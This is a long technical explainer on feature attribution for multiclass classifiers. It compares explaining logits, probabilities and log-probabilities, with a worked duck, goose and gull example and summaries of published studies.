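# Explaining any class a classifier could have chosen, and using such explanations to diagnose misclassifications

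## What a classifier outputs and what it means to explain one class

A multiclass classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the animal in them, emails by topic, or scans by diagnosis. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the large ones have far too many internal parameters for anyone to tell by reading them why an input was put in a particular class. Feature attribution is one family of techniques for explaining this. An attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel of an image, a word of a text, a column of a table) a number for how much it contributed to one output of the model. People mostly use attributions to explain the class the model chose, but the same techniques work for every other class. Explaining the other classes matters most when the model is wrong, because the correct class is then one of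 them.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

The last step before a classifier's answer is a list of raw scores, one for each class. The raw score of class c is its logit, z_c for short, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes s. Exponentials are positive, so every class gets a probability above zero, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this class also has the highest logit.

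Suppose a classifier has three classes, duck, goose and gull, and computes the logits 3.0, 3.5 and 1.0 for a photo of a duck. The exponentials are 20.1, 33.1 and 2.7, which sum to 55.9, so the probabilities are 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. The predicted class is goose, but the true class, given by the photo's label, is duck, so this is a misclassification. The classifier also computes a logit and a probability for gull, even though gull is much less likely than the other two.

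Real networks have many more non-top classes, meaning classes other than the predicted one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, so each photo had 999 non-top scores. The network's first choice was wrong on 39.7% of the validation photos, but the true class was missing from its top five on only 17.7%. The true class therefore ranked second to fifth on 22% of the photos. That network is long obsolete, but its errors show how much information can be lost by looking only at a classifier's top class.

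Three more quantities follow from the same logits. The log-probability of a class is log p_c, which is −1.02 for the duck. The log-odds are log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), the logarithm of the ratio between the class's probability and the combined probability of all the others. They are negative when the class's probability is below one half (−0.58 for duck) and positive when it is above (0.37 for goose). The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of the true class, here 1.02. It would be zero if the classifier gave the duck a probability of one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the labelled examples.

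### Target, baseline and completeness

An attribution method explains one number at a time, called its target. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. A network takes N input features and produces C outputs, S_1(x) to S_C(x). The user chooses an output c, and the method returns a list of N contributions to S_c(x), one for each feature. Choosing a different c changes the list, even though the input and the network stay the same. The software paper *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) likewise defines attributions as contributions to "a chosen model output". That output can be a logit or a probability, and the choice matters a good deal.

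Measuring how much a pixel contributed to a score also requires a baseline, a reference input that represents what the input looks like without that pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an all-black picture as the baseline for images and an input whose word vectors are all zero for text. They also want attributions to be complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the target's value at the actual input minus its value at the baseline. If the duck logit is 3.0 for the photo and 0 for the baseline, the features' contributions in a complete attribution add up to exactly 3.0.

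Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients (explained below) assigns one half to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns everything to the second feature, since only that feature changes. Both attributions add up to 1 and both are correct, but they explain different comparisons, so an attribution is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

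### How the main methods take a class

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network, and use its absolute value as the pixel's importance. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. Explaining a different class means differentiating that class's score instead. The gradient can miss a feature's importance where the score is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on that feature.

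Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and keeps the sign. Ancona and colleagues argue that a bare gradient is a local explanation, describing tiny changes around the input, whereas the product estimates a feature's whole effect relative to a baseline of zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it still depends on the slope at a single point, so flat regions remain a problem.

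Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The contribution of feature i to a target F is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature network above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, the feature travels a distance of 2, and the contribution is 1, which is the full change in the output. This holds generally: integrated gradients satisfies completeness. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, and a user can check whether the contributions add up as they should. Explaining another class means putting that class's score in the place of F.

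*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains image classifications at a coarser grain. It starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, that record where in the image various visual patterns occur. It takes the gradient of class c's logit with respect to every cell, averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative cells to zero. The result is a heat map (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks the paper discusses) of the regions that support class c. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map highlights the cat and the "boxer" map highlights the dog. Because the method drops negative cells, the map shows only evidence in favour of the class, and its cells do not add up to the score.

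Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards from a classifier's output to its input. Each neuron divides its "relevance" among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total is conserved from layer to layer. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to a classifier of newsgroup posts in *What is relevant in a text document?* To explain a chosen class, they set the relevance of its output neuron to that neuron's logit and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. They repeat the procedure for each class of interest.

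LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the probability of class c for each altered image. It then fits a small linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are left visible, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The paper covers the multiclass case in a footnote: "we explain each class separately".

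Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat features as the players. The method reveals the features one at a time in some order, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the actual output minus the expected output when no feature is known, so the baseline is an average over the data rather than a single input. The number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, beyond which programs have to approximate or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

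Even two complete methods with the same target and baseline can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line between them, the first feature is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. A Shapley calculation gives each feature one half, because whichever feature is changed from its baseline value second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". So when the explanations of two classes look different, it is worth first checking that the same method produced both.

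### The class is a free choice

The mathematics of these methods applies equally to every class, but explaining the predicted class is a widespread habit. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, describe gradient methods as first inferring a label and then propagating that predicted label back to the input. The example images in the papers on gradients and integrated gradients likewise show maps for the highest-scoring class. Ancona and colleagues, however, write that the usual target is the output for the correct class. The two conventions coincide when the input is correctly classified, but on a misclassified input they explain different classes, and a heat map captioned "explanation of the model's output" could show either. In the first item of their checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state exactly which output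 they explained, and whether it was a logit, a probability, a loss or something else.

Explanations of classes that a classifier did not choose are about as old as the explanation methods. For a 2013 competition in locating objects, Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of the five top-ranked classes of every image. The best-known early example is in the LIME paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues ran a photo containing an acoustic guitar through Google's Inception network. The network gave electric guitar a probability of 0.32, acoustic guitar 0.24 and Labrador 0.21. They explained each of the three classes separately, showing the patches of the image that counted most towards that class and greying out the rest. The patches for electric guitar included the fretboard, which they concluded was why the network had mistaken the acoustic guitar for an electric one. They added that such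 an explanation can increase trust in a classifier even when its top prediction is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable.

One picture is weak evidence for that. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so a patch that supports "electric guitar" may support "acoustic guitar" just as well, and the paper reports no test of whether hiding the fretboard changes the ranking. The example does show that the second- and third-ranked classes have their own explanations, and that these take little extra computation. Each altered image returns the probabilities of all classes at once, so LIME can reuse the same runs of the network and only has to fit a new linear model for each class. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each class, which adds little computation for a handful of classes.

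### The duck example in full

The duck photo is simple enough to take apart by hand. Suppose that the invented classifier is linear and responds to three features, all present in the photo: a bill, grass in the background and a green head. In a linear classifier each feature adds its value times a class-specific weight to the logit, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* sets out before turning to deep networks. With each feature equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and no constant term, the weights are themselves the contributions:

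| | Duck | Goose | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Green head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | **3.0** | **3.5** | **1.0** |
| **Probability** | **0.359** | **0.592** | **0.049** |

The baseline is an image with none of the three features. All its logits are 0, so softmax gives each class a probability of one third.

When the target is a logit, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values measured from this baseline all return the numbers in the table, where each class has a column that adds up to its logit. For the duck logit, the bill contributes 2, and the grass and the green head contribute 0.5 each. Every feature in the photo raised the duck logit, and together they took it from 0 to 3.0, but the probability of duck rose only from 0.333 to 0.359.

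## Explaining a class's raw score or its probability

The duck's probability barely rose because the same features raised the goose logit even more. A class's logit depends only on how the features count towards that class, while its probability also depends on how they count towards every other class. The same feature can therefore have a positive attribution for the logit and a negative one for the probability, or the reverse.

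Grass is such a feature. It contributes +0.5 to the duck logit, so a heat map of that logit would mark the grass as evidence for "duck". Without the grass, the duck logit falls from 3.0 to 2.5, but the goose logit falls further, from 3.5 to 2.0, and the gull logit stays at 1.0. The exponentials are now 12.2, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 22.3. The probability of duck therefore rises from 0.359 to 0.547, and the classifier labels the photo correctly. The heat map correctly explains the duck logit, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the classifier didn't choose "duck".

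### The derivative of softmax

The size of this effect follows from the softmax formula, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_s exp(z_s). A small change in the logit of class c itself moves both the numerator and the denominator, and the quotient rule gives p_c(1 − p_c). A small change in another logit z_i moves only the denominator, which gives −p_c p_i. One formula covers both cases:

∂p_c/∂z_i = p_c(δ_ci − p_i)

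where δ_ci is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. For the duck photo, the probability of duck rises at a rate of 0.230 per unit of the duck logit. It falls at a rate of 0.213 per unit of the goose logit and 0.017 per unit of the gull logit.

An input feature usually moves all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up its effects through each of them. With ∇ standing for the list of derivatives with respect to the input features, the result is

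∇p_c = p_c(∇z_c − Σ_s p_s∇z_s)

The sum on the right is an average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. A feature therefore raises the probability of class c only if it raises the logit of c by more than this average. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers made of learned equations, derives the same condition for proportional changes to a feature.

For grass, the average is 0.359 × 0.5 + 0.592 × 1.5 + 0.049 × 0 = 1.068. Grass raises the duck logit by 0.5, which is 0.568 below the average. Multiplying this difference, −0.568, by the duck's probability, 0.359, gives −0.204. The table compares the attributions for all three features.

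| | Duck logit | Duck probability, input times gradient | Duck probability, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Grass | 0.5 | −0.204 | −0.147 |
| Green head | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
| **Sum (before rounding)** | **3.0** | **−0.071** | **0.026** |

The bill contributes by far the most to the duck logit but the least to the duck probability. It adds 2 to the goose logit as well, so it only separates duck and goose from gull. The green head adds only 0.5, but it raises the duck logit alone.

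The two methods agreed on the logit but not on the probability. Softmax is curved, so the slope at the photo gives a poor estimate of the whole change from the baseline. As a result, the input-times-gradient column adds up to −0.071, even though the probability rose by 0.026. The contributions from integrated gradients add up to the correct 0.026. Grass is the main evidence against the duck under both methods.

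Grad-CAM follows the same formula because it builds its maps from gradients. Before it sets negative cells to zero, its map for the probability of class c is p_c times the difference between the logit map of class c and the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves that the probability map is a combination of this kind. Cai describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still under debate, and proposes a third target, ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), to overcome the limitations of both.

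In a two-class problem, a class's log-odds and its probability always rise and fall together, but their attributions can differ. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows this for a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. A feature's Shapley value for the log-odds depends only on that feature's own value, but its Shapley value for the probability also depends on the other features' values. In an example in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the order of the most important features changes when the target changes from log-odds to probability. With three or more classes, a feature's attribution for a single logit can even have the opposite sign from its attribution for the probability, as it does for grass.

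### Adding the same amount to every logit

The three rates for the duck photo sum to zero (0.230 − 0.213 − 0.017 = 0), so raising all the logits by the same small amount doesn't change the probability of duck. Larger amounts don't change it either, because adding g to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(g), and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator of softmax. This property is called shift invariance. It holds even when g is a function of the input, as long as g is the same for every class.

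Suppose someone lowers the weight of grass by 1 for every class, from 0.5, 1.5 and 0 to −0.5, 0.5 and −1. Every possible photo, with or without grass, gets the same probabilities as before, but the contribution of grass to the duck logit changes from +0.5 to −0.5. Raising the three original weights by 10 instead would make grass look like the overwhelming reason for "duck", again without changing any probability. The attributions of the probability stay the same in both cases.

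Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this point for neural networks in general. Adding an arbitrary function of the input, g(x), to every logit adds ∇g to every logit gradient but leaves the loss unchanged for every input and label. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own, and point out that much of the work on heat maps uses these quantities.

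Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a real network in this way. They used VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its last pooling layer outputs a stack of small grids that each cover the whole image. They added up the activations in the top-left cell of every grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This did not change the probabilities, but Grad-CAM maps of the logits now highlighted the top-left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM maps of the probabilities were the same for both networks.

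Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but the algebra guarantees that the outputs match on every image. Someone could upload an altered network of this kind to a public model repository, and comparing its predictions with those of the original would not reveal the alteration. Further training would not remove it either, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added amount is zero. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could also arise by accident in ordinary training, but they give no example.

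### Curves that mislead in additive models

Even without deliberate tampering, shift invariance can cause trouble for generalized additive models, which people choose because they are easy to read. In these models, each feature has its own curve for each class, and a class's logit is the sum of its curves' values at the given input. With two classes, one curve per feature is enough, and a rising curve means a rising probability. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. A physician can see directly from the plot of its age curve that the risk is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 67, jumps slightly at 67 (soon after the usual retirement age), and then rises faster.

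With three or more classes this no longer works, because a class's logit can rise while its probability falls. Zhang and colleagues plotted the logit curves of six toy models with three classes and one feature. All three curves rise in the first model, all three fall in the second, and some rise while others fall in the third. The other models have two curves that fall before all three rise, a big drop in the middle, or oscillations. Yet all six models make identical predictions, with the probability of class A rising and the probabilities of B and C falling as the feature increases. A domain expert reading the third model's curves would probably conclude that A and B both become more likely and only C less likely, which is wrong about B.

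Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms that the curves of a multiclass additive model should satisfy:

- **Monotonicity.** Wherever a class's curve for a feature rises, the logarithm of that class's predicted probability must not fall on average, and wherever the curve falls, it must not rise. The average is over the examples that have that value of the feature.
- **Smoothness.** Among all the sets of curves that give the same predictions, the model should use the one with the least total variation, measured by adding up squared slopes and squared jumps. Any jump that remains is then a real feature of the model.

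Their correction, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), works on a finished model. For each feature, it adds the same function to the curves of all the classes, which leaves every prediction unchanged because of shift invariance. If smoothness were the only goal, API would subtract the average slope across the classes at each point. Where this would give some class a slope of the wrong sign, API adjusts the amount subtracted just enough to correct the sign.

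A suitable amount always exists. Dividing the formula for ∇p_c by p_c gives the gradient of log p_c, which is the class's logit gradient minus an average that is the same for every class. The classes therefore have the same order whether they are ranked by the slope of their logits or of their log-probabilities. Subtracting a single amount from every logit slope can then make the slopes positive for classes whose probability is rising and negative for the others. In the duck example, the average of the three weights for grass is 0.67, and subtracting it leaves −0.17 for duck, +0.83 for goose and −0.67 for gull. These signs are right for the photo, where grass lowers the probabilities of duck and gull and raises that of goose.

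Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, nearly four million. The model sorted the infants into 12 classes: alive, the ten most common causes of death, and all other causes. Software for such models commonly fixes the curve of one base class at zero, here "alive", and draws the others relative to it. In the resulting plots, the curves for all 11 death classes fell as birthweight rose from 0 to 3,000 grams, and also fell as the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition, rose from 0 to 9. A medical expert who saw them asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

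After the correction, the plots differed by cause of death. Low birthweight was associated with a higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth, respiratory distress and bacterial sepsis. It raised the risk of sudden unexpected infant death only slightly, and the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in accidents. The risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of 1.5 kilograms and was lower for even smaller babies. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns agree with existing knowledge. The original plots were also correct, but they showed the odds of each cause of death against survival. Almost all infants survive, and low birthweight makes survival less likely, so the plots for every cause looked alike.

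The same caution applies to current software. InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, the documentation of a library for additive models, explains that a multiclass model stores one logit per class for every range of a feature's values. The library adds these logits and applies softmax only at the end, so the stored scores are contributions to logits, not to probabilities. Zhang and colleagues add that LIME has the same problem when someone compares its explanations of several classes, because each explanation is a small linear model.

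### The case for logits

Despite these problems, logit gradients in ordinary networks tend to pick out parts of the image that people also consider important. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation, which is also the best argument for using logits. A classifier's logits can also serve as a model of what the images in each class look like. If we define the joint probability density of an image x and a class i as exp(z_i(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one, then the probability of each class given the image is exactly the softmax formula. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of z_i is the gradient of log p(x | i), where p(x | i) is the density of images within class i.

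On this reading, the duck logit measures how typical the photo is of duck photos, whatever else it might resemble. A bill is typical of ducks even though geese have bills too, and ducks often stand on grass. The logit attributions of +2 and +0.5 are then sensible measures of what in this photo looks like a duck photo, while the probability attributions show what makes duck more likely than the alternatives.

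This reading holds only if the density implied by the logits resembles the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether the resemblance matters, using an 18-layer network and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. Besides an ordinary network, they trained one with an extra penalty that pulls the implied density towards the data (score matching), one with a penalty that pushes it away, and one with a penalty on large gradients. To see how well each network had captured its classes, they started from random images, changed them step by step to increase one class's logit, and ran a separate classifier on the results. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% with score matching, 80% with the gradient penalty and 16% with the penalty that pushed the density away.

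The quality of the heat maps followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map rated least important with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and maps from the network with the opposite penalty did worst. They then repeated the test on the ordinary network, using all four networks' maps. The maps from the two better networks preserved more of its accuracy than its own maps did.

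That last result counts against logit gradients as explanations of a particular classifier. If another network's map predicts a classifier's behaviour better than the classifier's own map does, the map's quality depends a good deal on how well it captures the images, as well as on how that classifier decides. The ordinary network also modelled images poorly, giving noisy pictures a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding tools based on logit gradients, or at least using them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. They also recommend measuring the effect of removing pixels by the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit measures only the implied density.

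A test in which the right answer is known gives more direct evidence in favour of logits. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever the trigger is present, so a good attribution of the class should highlight the trigger. One of its measures is the share of the trigger that falls within the highest-ranked pixels. Another replaces those pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image and checks whether the network still predicts the planted class.

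One study compared logits and probabilities as targets for nine attribution methods on three image collections. Gradient methods and path methods, which integrate gradients along a path, found more of the trigger when they explained the logit. On the replacement test, path methods again did better with logits, while results for gradient methods varied. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

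These results apply only partly to a losing class. The benchmark explains the class that the trigger forces the network to predict, often with near-certainty. The gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain, which puts probabilities at a disadvantage in this benchmark. The true class of a misclassified example may have a middling probability, like the duck's 0.359. The trigger also supports only one class, so the benchmark contains no equivalent of the grass, which supports two classes to different degrees.

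### The case for probabilities

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas argue that explanations should generally target probabilities rather than logits. They regard the probabilities as the classifier's real outputs, not just a convenient way of presenting the logits, because the training loss compares probabilities with labels. The logits are then an intermediate step. Some software takes logits as the input to its loss function, but it applies softmax internally before making the comparison.

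The loss for an example of class c is L = −log p_c, so its gradient is

∇L = −(1/p_c)∇p_c

The gradient of one class's probability is therefore enough to determine how each feature affects the loss. Using logits would require the gradients of all of them, since ∇L = Σ_s p_s∇z_s − ∇z_c. Lerma and Lucas restrict this argument to correctly classified examples, but the algebra only requires c to be the true class. It also holds for the misclassified duck, whose loss of 1.02 rises at a rate of 0.568 per unit of grass. An attribution of the true class's probability, unlike one of its logit, thus describes the error in terms of the loss used in training.

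Explaining a logit can also make features look important when they don't affect the decision. Suppose one feature raises every logit by the same large amount, and another raises every logit by the same small amount. Neither affects the probabilities, but a map of any single logit would show the first as much more important. Another training run could produce a network with the same probabilities but the roles of the two features reversed. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas think integrated gradients must be applied to probabilities. One of the method's founding principles is that two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions. If the outputs are probabilities, attributions of logits break this principle.

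Using probabilities still does not make gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fine, shallow ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while barely changing its value. This problem is milder than the one with logits in one respect, because the ripple must change the model's outputs at least slightly, whereas a shift of the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A more practical problem is that probability gradients become tiny when the classifier is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas therefore make an exception for Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single input and may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path, where some gradients are likely to be larger.

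The backdoor benchmark had the opposite results. Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and path methods did better with logits. A newer comparison supports Lerma and Lucas's result for path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of integrated gradients that starts from the baseline and adds the broad structure of an image before its fine detail. Switching the target from the probability to the logit worsened its evaluation score in all nine settings, by 0.129 on average. So experiments have not established that one target generally produces better maps, even within a single family of methods. But a single logit does not take the other classes into account, so someone who wants to know why the classifier preferred one class over others should explain a quantity that does.

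### Probability and log-probability

A probability and its logarithm contain the same information, and both take the other classes into account. One might expect their attributions to rank the features in the same order. For a plain gradient they do, because

∇log p_c = (1/p_c)∇p_c

At a given input, 1/p_c is a single positive number, so it scales all the attributions equally. For the duck photo, when the target is the log-probability, input times gradient gives the bill 0.049, the grass −0.568 and the green head 0.320. Each value is the attribution for the probability, divided by p_c = 0.359.

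Along the path that integrated gradients follows, however, p_c changes, and an attribution of the probability gives more weight than an attribution of the log-probability to the parts of the path where p_c is high. Suppose that only feature A matters in the first half of a path, where it raises a class's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, and only feature B matters in the second half, where it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60. When the target is the probability, A gets 0.09 and B gets 0.50. When the target is the log-probability, A gets more than B, because log(0.10/0.01) = 2.30 and log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79. Both attributions are complete and correct, but the first measures how much each feature added to the probability, while the second measures the factor by which each multiplied it, which is ten for A and six for B.

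In the duck example the order stays the same because the duck's probability remains between 0.33 and 0.38 along the whole path from the baseline to the photo. The effect is largest for classes whose probability changes by a large factor along the path. In an example from Lerma and Lucas that fits this account, maps of the probability and the log-probability were almost indistinguishable for Grad-CAM but visibly different for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that collects gradients along a path.

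### How much the choice changes in practice

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of target matters in a language model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing the next token is a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class, with its own logit and probability. Nguyen gave OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, 120 questions from a public question-answering collection and let it write answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen then used integrated gradients to explain the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the tokens the model chose, keeping everything else the same.

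The three targets gave quite different rankings of the prompt's tokens. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) and the average overlap between their top five tokens.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
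| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Agreement is lowest between the probability and its logarithm, even though a plain gradient would give a perfect correlation for this pair. The two targets rank the candidate answers in the same order, but their explanations rank the prompt tokens differently. About half of the top five tokens change with the target.

Some of this disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline, which makes the integral hard to approximate. Nguyen checked completeness for the logit on 60 of the questions and found that, even with 200 steps, the sum of the attributions typically differed from the actual change by 47% of that change. The rankings still carried some information, since removing tokens in order of their attributions beat random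 orders for 91% of the answer tokens. The measurement covers one method, one main model and short answers, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

When a paper doesn't state its target, readers can't infer it, because there is no shared default. In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey take the logit as the standard target for a multiclass model, whereas Nguyen lists the log-probability of the class as the standard target for a classifier. Nguyen proposes reporting five things with every attribution: the score it explains, what stays fixed during the calculation, which output it concerns, how the model produces that output, and which features can receive attribution. Specifying the features is especially important for language models, which also take their own earlier tokens as input.

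The checklist by Sarpong and Commey also covers the details of the calculation, including the baseline, the path and number of steps or the sampling method, and whether the numbers kept their signs or went through an absolute value, clipping or smoothing before display. Signs matter because a map of absolute values would show that grass is important to the duck's probability, but not that grass counts against it. Sarpong and Commey also advise researchers to confirm that two attributions have the same target and the same features before treating a difference between them as a real disagreement.

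The last column of the first table in this section could be adequately described as signed integrated gradients of the softmax probability of "duck" (the true class but not the predicted one), taken along a straight line from an input with no bill, grass or green head.

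## What follows from probabilities summing to one

Unlike a single logit, a class's probability reflects the evidence for every other class, but this also makes its attributions harder to interpret. The probabilities must sum to one, and each must lie between zero and one. Both constraints affect the attributions, especially those of losing classes.

### Attributions that cancel out across classes

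For many attribution methods, a feature's attributions for the probabilities of all the classes add up to exactly zero. Let A_i(F) be the attribution that a method gives to feature i when the target is F. The proof requires the method to be linear in its target, so that A_i(F + G) = A_i(F) + A_i(G), and to give every feature zero when the target is a constant. Then

Σ_c A_i(p_c) = A_i(Σ_c p_c) = A_i(1) = 0

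The first step uses linearity. The second holds because the probabilities add up to one for every input, including the baseline and any altered input. The third holds because 1 is a constant. Gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all meet both requirements, as long as the baseline and settings are the same for every class. Taking absolute values breaks the result, and so does setting negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does. The result also fails for logits, because their sum changes with the input. In the duck example, the bill's contributions to the three logits add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, not 0.

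The table shows the Shapley values for the duck photo when the targets are the three probabilities.

| | Duck | Goose | Gull | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | +0.058 | +0.065 | −0.123 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.145 | +0.275 | −0.131 | 0 |
| Green head | +0.112 | −0.081 | −0.031 | 0 |
| **Change from 0.333** | **+0.026** | **+0.259** | **−0.285** | **0** |

Each value is an average over the six orders in which the three features can join the baseline. The bill raises the duck's probability from 0.333 to 0.422 if it joins first, and from 0.332 to 0.359 if it joins last. The average increase over all six orders is 0.058.

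The green head has negative values for goose and gull, even though its weight for both classes is zero, because it raises the duck logit and so lowers the probabilities of the other two classes. Positive values can arise in the same way. If the photo also showed a short neck, which lowers the goose logit by 1 and doesn't change the other two, the probability of duck would rise from 0.359 to 0.574 and that of gull from 0.049 to 0.078. The short neck would then have a positive attribution for "gull", although the classifier has not learned any connection between short necks and gulls. A positive attribution for a class the classifier didn't choose may therefore mean only that the feature lowers another class's logit.

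With two classes, the two explanations have the same attributions with opposite signs, so the second adds nothing to the first. With three or more, reversing the signs of the predicted class's attributions gives the sum of the attributions for all the other classes, not the attributions for any particular one. Evidence for the wrong class is therefore not always evidence against the true class. The bill, for example, supports both goose and duck at the expense of gull.

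A feature's signed values always sum to zero across the classes, so a summary of its overall importance cannot simply add them. Adding absolute values gives 0.25 for the bill, 0.55 for the grass and 0.22 for the green head, but these totals do not show that the grass favours only the goose. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on naive Bayes classifiers, advises against such sums for this reason. To compare two examples, it recommends taking the difference for each feature and class separately before adding anything up.

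LIME does not always satisfy the zero-sum rule. It fits a separate linear model to each class's probabilities. If it uses the same altered inputs, weights and features for every class and leaves the intercept free, a feature's coefficients sum to zero across the classes, because the coefficients of a least-squares fit are linear in the values being fitted. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives this linearity for text classifiers when the number of altered texts is large.

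However, LIME often selects a few features for each class separately, which breaks the rule. Suppose it kept only two features per class in the duck example, and its coefficients were close to the Shapley values. It would keep grass and the green head for duck and for goose, but the bill and grass for gull. The bill's only coefficient would then be a negative one for gull, with no positive coefficient to balance it. Someone comparing the explanations could not tell whether the bill had no effect on the probability of duck or had been left out by the selection. *LIPEx* (Zhu, Cangelosi et al., 2023) points out that even running LIME once for every class does not guarantee a value for every feature in every class.

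### Large changes in evidence, small changes in probability

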